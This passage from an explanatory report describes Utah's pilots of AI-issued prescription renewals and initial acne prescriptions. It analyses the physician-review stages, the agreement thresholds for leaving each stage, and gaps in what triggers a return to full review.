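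State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but the board's main concern was renewal without a clinician's reassessment, which begins when that stage ends. Whether the pilot should go further depends on how many wrong renewals a physician would have stopped and how many patients would otherwise go without their medicine. The first five months give a rough estimate of the first number. At three months, the state had no robust evidence on the benefits.

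In response to the objections, Utah removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, and the AI office set up a joint working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The Nolla pilot

Utah has since allowed an AI to start prescriptions as well as renew them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October 2026, including one for initial acne prescriptions. Nolla Health, which runs that pilot, may treat only mild to moderate acne, with topical medicines.

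The state has set stricter conditions for choosing a new treatment than for renewing an old one, because the choice requires more judgement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three stages in its FAQ. In the first, two physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. In the third, physicians check at least 10% of cases a month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

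Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only if, over hundreds of cases, the AI agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no patient the rules exclude, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first physician would have missed that threshold, though the tasks are different. The FAQ doesn't give an exact number of cases, which matters because a system whose true agreement rate is 92% would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, but only about 3% over 300.

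Another rule excludes severe acne, which the FAQ defines by a score on a clinical scale. If the AI assigns that score, the rule depends on the AI's judgement, and a severe case that it grades as moderate would not be excluded. Physicians could check for such errors by grading a random sample of patients' photographs without seeing the AI's scores.

Nolla's terms also require the company to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, and a physician must then review every case again. The FAQ does not list a new model version or a gradual rise in errors among the events that restore full review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilot will have outside evaluators. They could look for both.
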